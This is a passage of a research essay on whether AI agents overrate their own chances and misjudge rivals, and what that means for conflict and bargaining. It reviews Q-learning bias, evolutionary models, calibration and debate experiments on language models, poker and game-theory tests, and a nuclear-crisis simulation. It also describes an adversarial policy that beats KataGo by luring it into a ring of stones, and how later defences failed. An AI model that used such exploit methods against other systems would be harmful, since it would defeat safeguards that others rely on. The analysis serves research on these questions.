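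Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) showed that the bias could be large in practice. They studied a deep Q-network, a system that had learned to play Atari video games, and compared the scores it predicted with the scores it earned. In some games the predictions were far too high. The double estimator reduced the error, and the system also became much better at several games.

The fix can leave an agent too pessimistic about its best option. Suppose one plan has a true 50% chance of success and the other 40%, with the same ten points of noise. The agent will pick the worse plan a quarter of the time, so the double estimate averages 47.5%. That is accurate for the plans the agent picks, but lower than the better plan's 50%. The single estimate averages 52.5%.

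This may apply less to language models, which developers do not usually train with Q-learning. The common methods reward a model for results it obtained instead of for the highest of several predictions, so the Atari results are weak evidence about how such models will judge themselves. But any agent that thinks of several plans, rates them and adopts the one with the highest rating can make the same mistake, whatever its training. To avoid it, the agent would have to rate its chosen plan again with fresh evidence or trust its highest ratings less.

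### Competition among agents

Overconfidence could also spread because it helps those who have it. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011), Johnson and Fowler imagine two individuals who can each claim a resource worth r. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one wins the resource.

| An individual's choice | Payoff if the rival claims | Payoff if the rival does not |
|---|---|---|
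| Claims, and is stronger | r − c | r |
| Claims, and is weaker | −c | r |
| Does not claim | 0 | 0 |

Each individual claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger than its rival. It may misjudge the rival, and in a simple version of the model it overrates or underrates the rival by the same amount, e, with equal probability. It may also misjudge itself by adding a fixed amount, k, when it estimates its own capability. An individual with a positive k is overconfident.

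Suppose everyone is unbiased except for one individual with a very small positive k. This changes its behaviour only in two kinds of close call:

- It is stronger by slightly less than e, but it overrates its rival. Without the extra confidence it would have given up a prize it could have won. Now it claims, and its rival does the same half the time, so it gains r − c/2 on average.
- It is weaker by slightly more than e, but it underrates its rival. Now it claims, its rival always does too, and it loses c.

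If the two cases are equally common, overconfidence is an advantage when r − c/2 is greater than c, or when the prize is worth more than one and a half times the cost of fighting. Most of the examples so far meet this condition easily, since fighting costs each side a tenth of the prize. The advantage also depends on uncertainty. If individuals could judge each other perfectly, a little overconfidence would only lead them into fights they would lose.

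The model makes overconfidence look more useful than it is because its individuals follow a poor rule, claiming a prize only if they think they are stronger, however valuable it is. If the prize r is worth ten times the cost of a fight, an individual should claim it even with only a 20% chance of winning, because a fight is then worth 0.2r − 0.1r = 0.1r on average. The model therefore shows that competition can favour boldness, but an individual that weighed expected gains against losses could be just as bold without any false belief.

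The difference between boldness and overconfidence matters once agents can bargain, which the individuals in Johnson and Fowler's model cannot do. A bold agent with accurate beliefs will still settle when a deal is better than fighting, but an overconfident one may not.

AI training resembles this model only loosely. Some developers train populations of agents against each other and keep the most successful. But training can change how an agent makes decisions as well as what it believes, so the agent has less need of overconfidence to make up for a bad decision rule. Most language-model training also doesn't involve contests over a prize. The closest parallel may be the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested, which compared two versions of an answer and chose the more confident one, regardless of accuracy. In that case, confidence helped an answer gain approval rather than helping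 an agent win a fight.

In Johnson and Fowler's model, individuals never change how much they overrate themselves. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies agents that learn from experience but interpret it through a mistaken model of the world. For example, an agent might be convinced that the result of a contest depends only on its own strategy, not its opponent's. It can still update its beliefs about how well each strategy works from the results, but it can never reach the truth, because its model rules the truth out.

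In a September 2025 version of the paper, He and Libgober show that such a model can do badly when it is rare and well when it is common. Suppose agents with model X always earn 2 from a contest, while agents with model Y earn 1 when they believe fights bring large losses and 3 when they believe the losses are small. Suppose also that Y agents come to believe the losses are large when they face X agents, and small when they face each other. A few Y agents in a population of X agents will then earn 1, less than the X agents around them. Once most agents use Y, they mainly meet each other, come to believe the losses are small, and earn 3.

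This reversal is possible only because Y agents learn different things from different opponents. If beliefs never changed, X agents that did better than Y agents against both kinds of opponent would also do better in any mixture of the two.

He and Libgober also identify conditions under which a population with a correct model can lose out to agents with a mistaken one, but only if the mistaken agents learn. The most successful invader they construct resembles the agent that thinks only its own strategy matters. It ignores what its opponent does, so it behaves as if it had committed in advance. Opponents can recognise it and know what it will do, so they do best by adapting. An AI system known to its rivals for overrating itself might gain concessions in the same way, as long as those rivals did not overrate themselves too.

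This may be closer to the situation of AI agents after deployment. Training largely fixes which explanations an agent will consider, but the agent can still learn from its records and observations. If so, a small trial could mislead a developer, because a few mistaken agents might lose to well-calibrated ones in testing but do well once there were thousands of them. He and Libgober's result does not show that this will happen, since it is a theorem about idealised learners and concerns mistaken models in general, not overconfidence in particular.

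### Practice against copies of oneself

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mostly through self-play, in a very large number of games against copies of itself. In every position it estimates its probability of winning, and training adjusts these estimates to match how the games ended. The estimates therefore reflect its chance of beating a player like itself. They can be well calibrated for that kind of opponent and still be badly wrong for another.

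In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo had enough search time to play at a superhuman level. Human amateurs can beat the attacking program. It wins against KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo predicts an almost certain win until shortly before it loses the ring, when it is too late to save the game.

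Both players can see the whole board, so KataGo had full information about the position. If KataGo and the attacking program had bargained over the result instead of playing on, KataGo would have demanded nearly the whole prize when its real chance of winning was less than 3%. No single rating can capture KataGo's strength, because KataGo easily beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo.

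Self-play can also make an agent underestimate itself. At the start of a game, KataGo estimates its odds as roughly even, which is far too pessimistic against an amateur. But rivals that expect to lose will try to avoid a fight, and a rival that knows about one of the agent's weaknesses can choose to fight where it matters. The fights that take place may therefore be the ones where the agent is most overconfident.

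Wang and colleagues' program could practise against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and could use KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Many rivals would lack this advantage. An AI system could do the same to a rival whose weights were public or stolen, but not to one it had never encountered. However, players without this access could also exploit the weakness. One of the authors, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

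Later attempts to remove the weakness had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, each against a newly trained attacker. The new attackers won 91% of games against a KataGo whose developers had added examples of the ring strategy to its training, 81% against one trained in repeated rounds against successive attackers, and 78% against one built on a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

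## How well current models judge their own chances

Researchers can ask a language model how likely it is to succeed at almost any task, let it try, and compare its estimates with the results. In most such experiments the model works alone, and its estimates are usually too high. One experiment had models debate each other, which is closer to a dispute between rivals because only one side can win. Its results also suggest overconfidence, but they are harder to interpret.

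### Estimates on solo tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short programming tasks. Before attempting each task, a model stated the probability that it would solve it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

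A second experiment tested whether this overconfidence leads to bad decisions. Each model was offered nine programming jobs, one at a time, and could turn any of them down. A completed job earned $1 and a failed one cost $1. Barkan and colleagues chose the jobs so that the model had an even chance of being able to do each one. Accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the jobs it could do would earn 50 cents per offer. Before each decision, the model could see how its earlier jobs had turned out.

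Across 512 such sequences, GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its estimates and made almost no money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat and by the fifth offer was accepting only about half the jobs, which raised its profits, but it did not get better at telling which jobs it could do. All the models still put their average chance of success above 50%, although they had failed about half the time.

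Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their inflated estimates. The models accepted and declined jobs much as an expected-utility maximiser with the same estimates would have. This matters for bargaining because we could infer little about conflict from an agent's stated chance of winning if the agent ignored it when deciding what to do.

Many of the larger models were also risk-averse and turned down jobs they thought they would probably complete. Risk aversion could offset some overconfidence in a dispute. Suppose an agent puts its chance of winning at 70% but would accept as little as a guaranteed 55% of the prize instead. It will bargain like a risk-neutral agent that puts its chance at 55%.

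In a third experiment, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on 499 multi-step software repairs and estimated their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, but they also gained confidence, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. An agent that behaved this way in a losing fight would see less and less reason to offer terms.

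Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others. Success in this experiment meant passing a fixed set of tests, so some of the apparent overconfidence could come from working repairs that failed those tests.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder software tasks. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. It gave one estimate before the work began and another after reading the finished solution. In another version, it had instructions to look for bugs in the solution before giving an estimate.

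| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after reading the solution | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

In the paper's headline result, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 77% but succeeded only 22% of the time. Its estimates before starting work were even further off. Looking for bugs made all three models' estimates more accurate, but each was still too optimistic by at least 20 percentage points.

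Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates during the work, and these fell over time. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through a task, the average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 58% to 17%, which is below its actual success rate. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the Sonnet models' estimates had risen. The two experiments used different models and tasks. Also, Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer and told it to consider signs of confusion.

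The observers grew more doubtful without getting better at predicting how the task would end. With Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed.

Such errors are easy to correct on average. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates with a standard statistical correction, and its calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling does not change which tasks get the higher estimates. Between a solution that worked and one that failed, GPT-5.2-Codex gave the working one the higher estimate only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) reports a similar figure of about 60% for the confidence an agent stated in its own actions on difficult coding tasks. A second model that read the same material scored 82.5%, based on the probabilities it gave to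 the agent's proposed actions.

An agent could therefore be well calibrated on average and still enter fights it will lose. An agent that wins 35% of its fights and puts its chance at 35% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it overrates its chances against every strong opponent.

Models were still overconfident on solo tasks in late 2026. *Blind Spots*, a paper from October 2026, tested models on two sets of tasks that they carry out by typing commands into a computer. Every model overestimated its chances before starting. GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, overestimating its chances by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its chances by 38 and 41 points. The models lowered their estimates on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

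These gaps may not hold for the strongest systems. Barkan et al. and Kaddour et al. tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) lists among the current frontier models.

### Why solo tasks are not enough

A model that overestimates its score on a hard task doesn't necessarily expect to beat its rivals. Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their own performance on hard tasks but overestimate other people's even more, so they rank themselves too low. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate themselves but underestimate others even more, so they rank themselves too high. If language models followed the same pattern, they could be overconfident about difficult programming tasks and still overrate their opponents.

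In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested three older models, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Like people, the models were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, but their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's does. Their calibration also depended heavily on how they were asked for their confidence. On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o got 35% of answers right, with a calibration error of 48.5 percentage points when it gave its answer and confidence together. The error was 16 points when it was asked only to estimate how many of ten questions it could answer.

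The ranking results were less like those for people. When Xu and colleagues assigned the models different roles, the models expressed more confidence as an "expert" than as a "layman", although their accuracy was about the same in both. A model that relied on such labels could misjudge a rival because of how its prompt described the rival. But the experiment involved no actual opponent, so it cannot show whether models expect to win contests.

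### Debates in which both sides expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen used debates to test how well models judge their own chances. Their ten models included GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the main experiment, different models debated each other 60 times on six policy questions, such as whether large economies should share a carbon trading market.

Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. The two sides wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's, and in later rounds they could read all earlier rounds. After each speech, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 that it would win, and Prasad and Nguyen treat these bets as probabilities.

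In three more sets of 60 debates, each model faced a copy of itself and was told in the prompt that the copy was equally capable. In one set, the prompt also gave the model's chance of winning as exactly 50%. In another, the bets were public.

| Opponent and conditions | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates with both closing bets above 75% | Joint cost of fighting needed for a deal, at the opening average |
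|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% | 45.8% of the prize |
| A copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| A copy, with the odds given as 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% | None |
| A copy, with public bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 27.0% |

The last column applies the bargaining model's condition for a deal. If two sides each put their chance of winning at 72.9%, their estimates add up to 145.8%. They could settle only if their combined losses from fighting would be at least 45.8% of the prize, more than twice the 20% used in most of the examples so far. By the closing speeches, this minimum had risen to 66.5%.

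These averages hide large differences between models. When DeepSeek's chat model faced a copy of itself, its opening estimate of its chance of winning averaged 54.6%, so two copies could settle if their combined losses from fighting were a little over 9% of the prize. Gemini 2.0 Flash opened at only 43% against a copy, while a small DeepSeek reasoning model opened at 77%.

Telling the models that their odds of winning were 50% brought their average opening bet down to exactly 50%, but partly by coincidence, because low bets offset high ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash opened at 36% and GPT-4o mini at 57%. The average then rose by seven points during the debates, although the models had learned nothing that should have changed the odds. Only o3-mini bet 50% in every opening and closing round.

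Making the bets public had almost no effect. Prasad and Nguyen compare the opening bets, which averaged 63.5% with public betting and 64.1% with private betting. But each model placed its opening bet before it could see its opponent's, so the later rounds are a better test. The difference was small in those rounds too, and both models still ended with bets above 75% in a third of the debates. Rational agents with a common prior who kept exchanging honest estimates would have come to agree.

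The models might not converge if they suspected each other of bluffing, but there is little sign that they bluffed. Prasad and Nguyen used another model to compare each bet with the private reasoning behind it. That model classed 10% of the public bets and 12% of the private bets as too high for the reasoning.

Prasad and Nguyen say the models did not learn the odds in the public debates, but the prompt they print for these debates gives the odds as exactly 50%. If the models saw that prompt, the same statement of the odds brought the average down to 50% when bets were private but had no such effect when they were public. The result would then be much weaker evidence that an agent will adopt accurate odds when it receives them.

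Two other variations changed how the models were prompted to think about their opponents. In one, a model faced a copy of itself but was told its opponent was a highly skilled debater. The average opening bet was 63.9%, almost the same as when the models knew they were facing a copy, though it rose less during the debate. In the other, Prasad and Nguyen asked each model to consider why its opponent might win as well as why it might win itself. The average opening bet was 67%, and it rose by only three points during the debate instead of eleven.

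### Whether the bets are really too high

In a single debate, both sides can be more than 75% confident of winning without either having made a mistake, although Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both to have more than a 75% chance. After the opening speeches, each debater has seen only its own speech. That speech may be excellent, but the debater has no evidence yet that its opponent's is just as good.

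However, private information cannot explain why the debaters' estimates of their chances of winning averaged 72.9%. Every debate has one winner and one loser, so well-calibrated estimates would average about 50% over many debates, whatever each debater knew.

In their closing bets, both sides put their chances of winning above 75% in 37 of the 60 debates between different models, and exactly one side did in another 19, which makes 93 such bets. Each debate has only one winner, so at most 56 of these bets could have been right. When the models put their chances above 75%, they therefore won at most about 60% of the time.

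This is useful because Prasad and Nguyen could not reliably establish who won. Their panel of six AI judges was unanimous in only 23 of the 60 debates, and it gave 72% of the victories to the side opposing the motion. If opposing really was that much easier, a debater on that side could reasonably have bet 70%, but its opponent should then have bet 30%, so the average would still be 50%. The same applies to debates between copies.

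The rise in confidence is further evidence of error. A debater with accurate beliefs may become more confident during one debate, but not on average across many, because its first estimate should already reflect any improvement it expects. By the end, the two sides had also read nearly the same speeches, so they had less reason to disagree than at the start.

The size of the error is uncertain. Prasad and Nguyen also ran 28 debates with an extra round of rebuttals, using the five models that could follow the format. The average opening bet was only 49.7%, and it later rose to 58.6%. They suggest that the opening average was low because of the particular models that took part. But in the main experiment, the same five models opened at about 73% on average against different models and at 59% against copies of themselves. The models also did not know about the extra round when they made their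 opening bets, so the low figure is hard to explain.

The bets may also be poor measures of belief, because the rules in the paper's appendix don't reward a debater for betting its true probability. Each debater starts with 100 tokens, the winner receives both bets, and the loser forfeits its own. If the winner's own bet counts as profit, a debater that thinks it has a 60% chance of winning should bet everything. If the winner only gets its own bet back, every debater should bet nothing. Still, the models mostly seem to have treated the bets as probabilities, since their average bet was 50% when the prompt gave them a 50% chance of winning.

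### Why a debate is a weak stand-in for a conflict

The models in these debates never had to choose between fighting and settling, because they had no prize to divide and received no offers. A model that reports an 80% chance of winning might still accept half of a prize if refusing could harm it. Barkan and colleagues' job offers provide some evidence that models act on their estimates, but those models were deciding whether to attempt a task, not whether to fight an opponent.

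Debating may have made the models more confident. The templates required them to explain in the rebuttal why they were winning, and in the closing speech why any points they had lost did not undermine their case. The models placed their bets immediately after writing these arguments. The average rose by only three points when they also had to consider how they might lose, which suggests that one-sided argument was part of the cause. People who argue for a side seem to have a similar problem. American college debaters in a 2007 study estimated their chance of winning at 65% on average.

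The result is still relevant to conflict, since an AI agent that negotiates for a company or a government would also spend much of its time arguing for one side. But it is risky to apply the 72.9% figure to an agent that is privately calculating whether to attack. Such an agent might also have relevant information that the debaters lacked, such as records of past contests or measurements of its opponent's resources.

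The debates also show little about how agents would behave after losing. The models received no verdicts during the experiment, so they could not learn that they had been too confident. In Barkan and colleagues' job experiment, where models did learn their results, some became more cautious and others hardly changed.

The evidence on each model is also thin, because each placed only about 12 opening bets per set of conditions, over the same six policy questions. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the debates are better evidence that language models can have this problem than that the newest ones still do.

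### Evidence that some models judge themselves accurately

Newer models do not always overrate themselves. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models explain how risky different kinds of merchant are for a payment network. Each model then scored all five sets of explanations out of 10, including its own. Twenty-six payments industry experts scored the same explanations without knowing which model wrote them.

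| Model | Its score for its own work | Experts' score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | 8.81 | −0.01 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 9.08 | 8.88 | +0.20 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | 7.73 | +0.79 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | 8.05 | +1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | 8.20 | +1.14 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the two models that the experts rated highest, were also the most accurate about themselves. Wang and colleagues conclude that these two models are realistic about their own work. But all five models may tend to give high scores, and these two may have happened to deserve them. If every model had given itself a 9 regardless of quality, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet would have been within 0.2 points of the experts' ratings, and the other three would have been 0.8 to 1.3 points too high. The actual differences are fairly close to these.

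Comparisons between models avoid some of this problem. GPT-5.1 scored Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 9.02, higher than it scored itself, and the experts also put Claude slightly ahead. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest self-score of the five, but the experts ranked it third. Each model's bias went in the same direction when Wang and colleagues hid the authors' names, so the direction probably did not depend on the model knowing whose work it was scoring.

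Kaddour and colleagues made a similar comparison with software solutions, using 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 74% chance that its own solutions worked and a 51% chance that Gemini 3 Pro's did. Gemini also rated GPT's solutions above its own, at 91% against 72%, which suggests that GPT's ratings were not simply favouritism. Over the full 100 tasks, GPT succeeded more often, at 35% against 22%. Both models therefore ranked the two correctly, though both greatly overestimated how often either would succeed. If this pattern held in a conflict, the shared overestimate would matter less than the correct ranking.

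Scoring quality is still different from estimating the odds of winning, and none of these models was competing for anything. In *The Token Games* (2026), models competed by setting programming puzzles for each other. If a model gets its own puzzle wrong, its opponent gains a point. If the opponent solves the puzzle, the turn is a draw. A model therefore does best by setting a puzzle that it can solve and its opponent cannot.

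Across all the models, opponents solved 55.6% of the puzzles, while the models that set them got only 28.2% wrong. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly overconfident and gave wrong solutions to 51.2% of its own puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was usually underconfident, and its opponents solved 82% of the puzzles it set.

Sonnet may have set easy puzzles out of prudence, since a draw is better than losing a point. It may instead have misjudged itself or its opponents. It may have doubted that it could solve anything harder, and so might concede too much in a dispute. Or it may have underrated its opponents' ability to solve its puzzles, a mistake that makes an agent more likely to start a fight it loses.

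## How well current models judge an opponent

Researchers have mostly used games to test how well language models judge opponents. In these games, a model has to work out how clever its opponent is, what cards it holds or what strategy it follows. There is less evidence on how well models judge resolve, and the most detailed comes from a simulated nuclear crisis in which models forecast each other's actions every turn. The models made large mistakes in most of these experiments, but some of the mistakes would make an agent too cautious rather than too ready to fight.

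### How rational models expect others to be

In a game that economists have used for decades, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. A player who expects the others to guess 33 should guess 22, and one who expects them to guess 22 should guess 15. If all the players expect each other to continue this reasoning indefinitely, they all guess 0. A lower guess therefore suggests that a player thinks its opponents are more rational.

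Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tried this game on 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model played 50 times under each of three prompts, which described the opponents as humans, as "other AI models" or as "AI models like you". Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans, typically 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. The other seven, mostly older or smaller models, made little distinction or followed no sensible pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 against all three kinds of opponent.

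Kim concludes that the 21 models consider themselves the most rational, followed by other AIs and then humans. The gap between AIs and humans is large and appears in all 21 models. The evidence that models rank themselves above other AIs is weaker. Only eight had a lower median guess against models like themselves than against other AIs. Twenty had a lower average guess, and the median count is smaller partly because 12 models already had a median of 0 against both and could not go lower. Some of the differences are also tiny. Claude Opus 4.1's median fell only from 8 to 7.75, while Claude Opus 4's fell from 8.25 to 3.25. Kim acknowledges that the ranking may depend on the exact prompt wording.

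A lower guess is not necessarily an error, because the best guess depends on what opponents do. A guess of 20 is right if humans average 30, and Kim reports that people's most common guesses are between about 22 and 33. The models may therefore have judged humans fairly well.

The models were less accurate about each other. If all 28 had played together, each making its average guess against AIs, the average would have been about 8.6 and the winning number about 5.8. The 12 models that typically guessed 0 would have been further from that number than Claude Sonnet 4, which typically guessed 9. A guess of 0 is correct against perfectly rational players, but many of their opponents were not perfectly rational.

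A model can also guess lower against "AI models like you" without overrating itself. If every opponent reasons exactly as the player does, they will all give the same number, and 0 is the only number that equals two-thirds of itself. The prompt also describes the opponents, so a model that guesses lower is treating them as tougher to beat. This isn't overplacement, because a player that thinks its opponents are as rational as itself has no reason to expect to win. Similarly, the models in Prasad and Nguyen's debates were less confident against copies of themselves than against different models.

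Overestimating a rival's rationality can still cause a fight. Suppose A would win with probability 0.6, and fighting would use up resources worth 0.1 of the prize on each side. A correctly calculates that a well-informed B would accept a demand for 0.7 of the prize, and demands that much. But if B overrates its own chance of winning by only 0.1, it will refuse any demand above 0.6.

### Reading an opponent's cards and habits

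Poker resembles a dispute between rivals more closely, because an opponent's cards are hidden and its bets are evidence of how strong they are. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B what it believed about its opponent's cards 1,084 times during two-player poker. They compared its answers with two sets of correct probabilities, one based only on the cards and the other also on the opponent's actions.

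The model gave "trash" hands a 17% probability when the correct figure was 66%, so it greatly overestimated its opponent's strength. Suppose an agent would beat a weak rival 80% of the time and a strong one 30% of the time. If 66% of rivals are weak, its chance of winning is 63%. If it believes only 17% are weak, it will estimate its chance at about 39% and concede far more than it needs to. In a dispute, this error would expose the agent to exploitation but make it less likely to refuse a settlement.

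The model also learned little from how its opponent played. Its beliefs were slightly closer to the probabilities calculated without the opponent's actions than to those calculated with them. When its beliefs did change, the changes were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the changes it should have made (a correlation of about 0.06). A rival could perhaps shift such an agent's beliefs almost as much with a weak signal as with a strong one. This result comes from one 2024 model, and newer ones may do better.

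*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested the same Llama model along with Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and found that the models updated their beliefs less accurately as a game went on. In the simplest game, a model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent of one of two types. If one type plays action A 80% of the time and the other 40%, the odds that the opponent is the first type should double each time it plays A. Sobotka and colleagues compared how much a model's odds changed after each round with how much they should have changed.

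Researchers measured the model's beliefs by asking it directly and by training a simple statistical tool, called a probe, to predict hidden facts about the game from the model's internal activity. In early rounds, the beliefs found by the probe changed much more accurately than the model's stated beliefs. But by round 10, the correlation between actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. In a three-player poker game and a game about finding a player with a hidden identity, it fell that far by the third turn. The changes also became too small. An agent with this problem would respond less and less to evidence that it had misjudged a rival, even as a long dispute produced more of that evidence.

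The models did worse still when they had to combine several inferences. The larger ones could identify an opponent's type more than 75% of the time if the prompt stated how often each type played each action. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds. In the hardest version, the prompt described only what each type stood to gain, so the model first had to work out how each would play, and accuracy was sometimes close to the 50% expected from guessing. Judging a rival's resolve similarly requires inferring from its behaviour how much it values a prize and how much it minds the losses from fighting.

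What a model says about its opponent may not be the best guide to what it will do. Sobotka and colleagues found that the probe was more accurate than the model's own answers in four of five comparisons. In the simplest game, a player that made the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model about 95% of the time. This suggests that better information about a rival would not automatically lead to better decisions. It does not prove that the model had a belief and ignored it, since a probe can find information that the model does not use. In Barkan and colleagues' job experiment, models mostly acted in line with their stated estimates, but that experiment involved no opponent.

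Playing an opponent for longer did not help much in another poker experiment. In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), three Claude Sonnet 4 agents played each other for up to 100 hands in each of 20 sessions. In half of the sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands. Those with notes soon began to describe their opponents as aggressive or timid, predict how they would respond to certain bets, and bluff opponents they expected to fold. Agents without notes did none of this, although they still bluffed.

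Lin and Hou checked 56 of these labels against how the opponents had played, and 55.4% were right about the direction in which an opponent differed from the others, which is not significantly better than chance. Stronger labels tended to go with larger differences in behaviour, so the agents may have been better at noticing that an opponent was unusual than at identifying how. The labels also seemed to affect the agents' own play. Agents with notes changed their play about twice as much after first labelling an opponent as agents without notes did over a similar period, although one statistical test of this effect was inconclusive.

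All the players in the experiment were the same model, so there may have been few lasting differences for them to find. An agent that sees patterns in a few dozen hands between near-identical players is overinterpreting noise, but it might still recognise a rival that really differed.

### Mistaking retaliation for hostility

An agent's own behaviour can produce the evidence that misleads it. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das, Dube and colleagues (2026) had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. A player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

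The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five simple programs. One always defected. Another, tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied the model's previous move. The prompt did not name the program and included only the last ten rounds.

Das and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence of its written reasoning and asked what kind of opponent it thought it faced. Against tit for tat, it ended almost half of the rounds with the wrong answer. As rounds of mutual defection accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit for tat for a program that always defects, and kept defecting in response. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong answer, the model had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning, then changed its answer. It also expressed less confusion as the games went on, whether or not its belief was correct.

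Some of these mistakes were unavoidable. After both players have defected for ten rounds, tit for tat looks the same as a program that always defects, so even an ideal reasoner could not distinguish them using the record it was shown. But the model could have found out by cooperating once and watching the next move. Under commonly used payoffs, a player gets 0 for cooperating with a defector, 1 when both defect and 3 when both cooperate. The model would lose one point by running the test, and would gain two points in every later round if it restored cooperation. An agent that is confident its opponent is hostile has no reason to run such a test.

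The same thing could happen in a dispute between AI systems. If system A is already fighting system B, it sees only that B fights back, and may wrongly conclude that B will never settle. This mistake is about B's strategy, not its strength, so A could make it even if both sides agreed on who would win.

### Forecasting an opponent in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how well models judge what an opponent is willing to do. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

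Seven scenarios gave the two sides different reasons to fight, such as a test of an alliance or a race for rare minerals. Nine games were open-ended and could last 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

In every turn, a model went through the same steps:

- It assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility, with a record of what the opponent had recently announced and done.
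- It forecast the opponent's next action and said how confident it was.
- It chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which did not have to match.

Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number, which the models did not see. Returning to the starting positions counted as 0, an all-out conventional war as 100, a limited nuclear strike as 450 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000.

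The simulation's rules favoured aggression. In each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A lead of five points won the game. The models could withdraw or surrender, but they could not agree to divide the territory. None of them chose any of the eight options that conceded ground. A player that only wanted to win had little reason to concede under these rules, though Payne finds the result alarming. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how models judge each other than about whether they would settle.

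Payne compared each forecast with what the opponent did.

| Model | Average error | Average bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

Payne calls the models generally accurate, and many individual forecasts are, but an average error of 85 points is nearly as large as the whole range from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The steps between nuclear options are much bigger, so a few unpredicted nuclear attacks can account for much of the average. The main text gives these figures for the open-ended games, but the appendix gives them for all 21, so it is unclear which games they describe.

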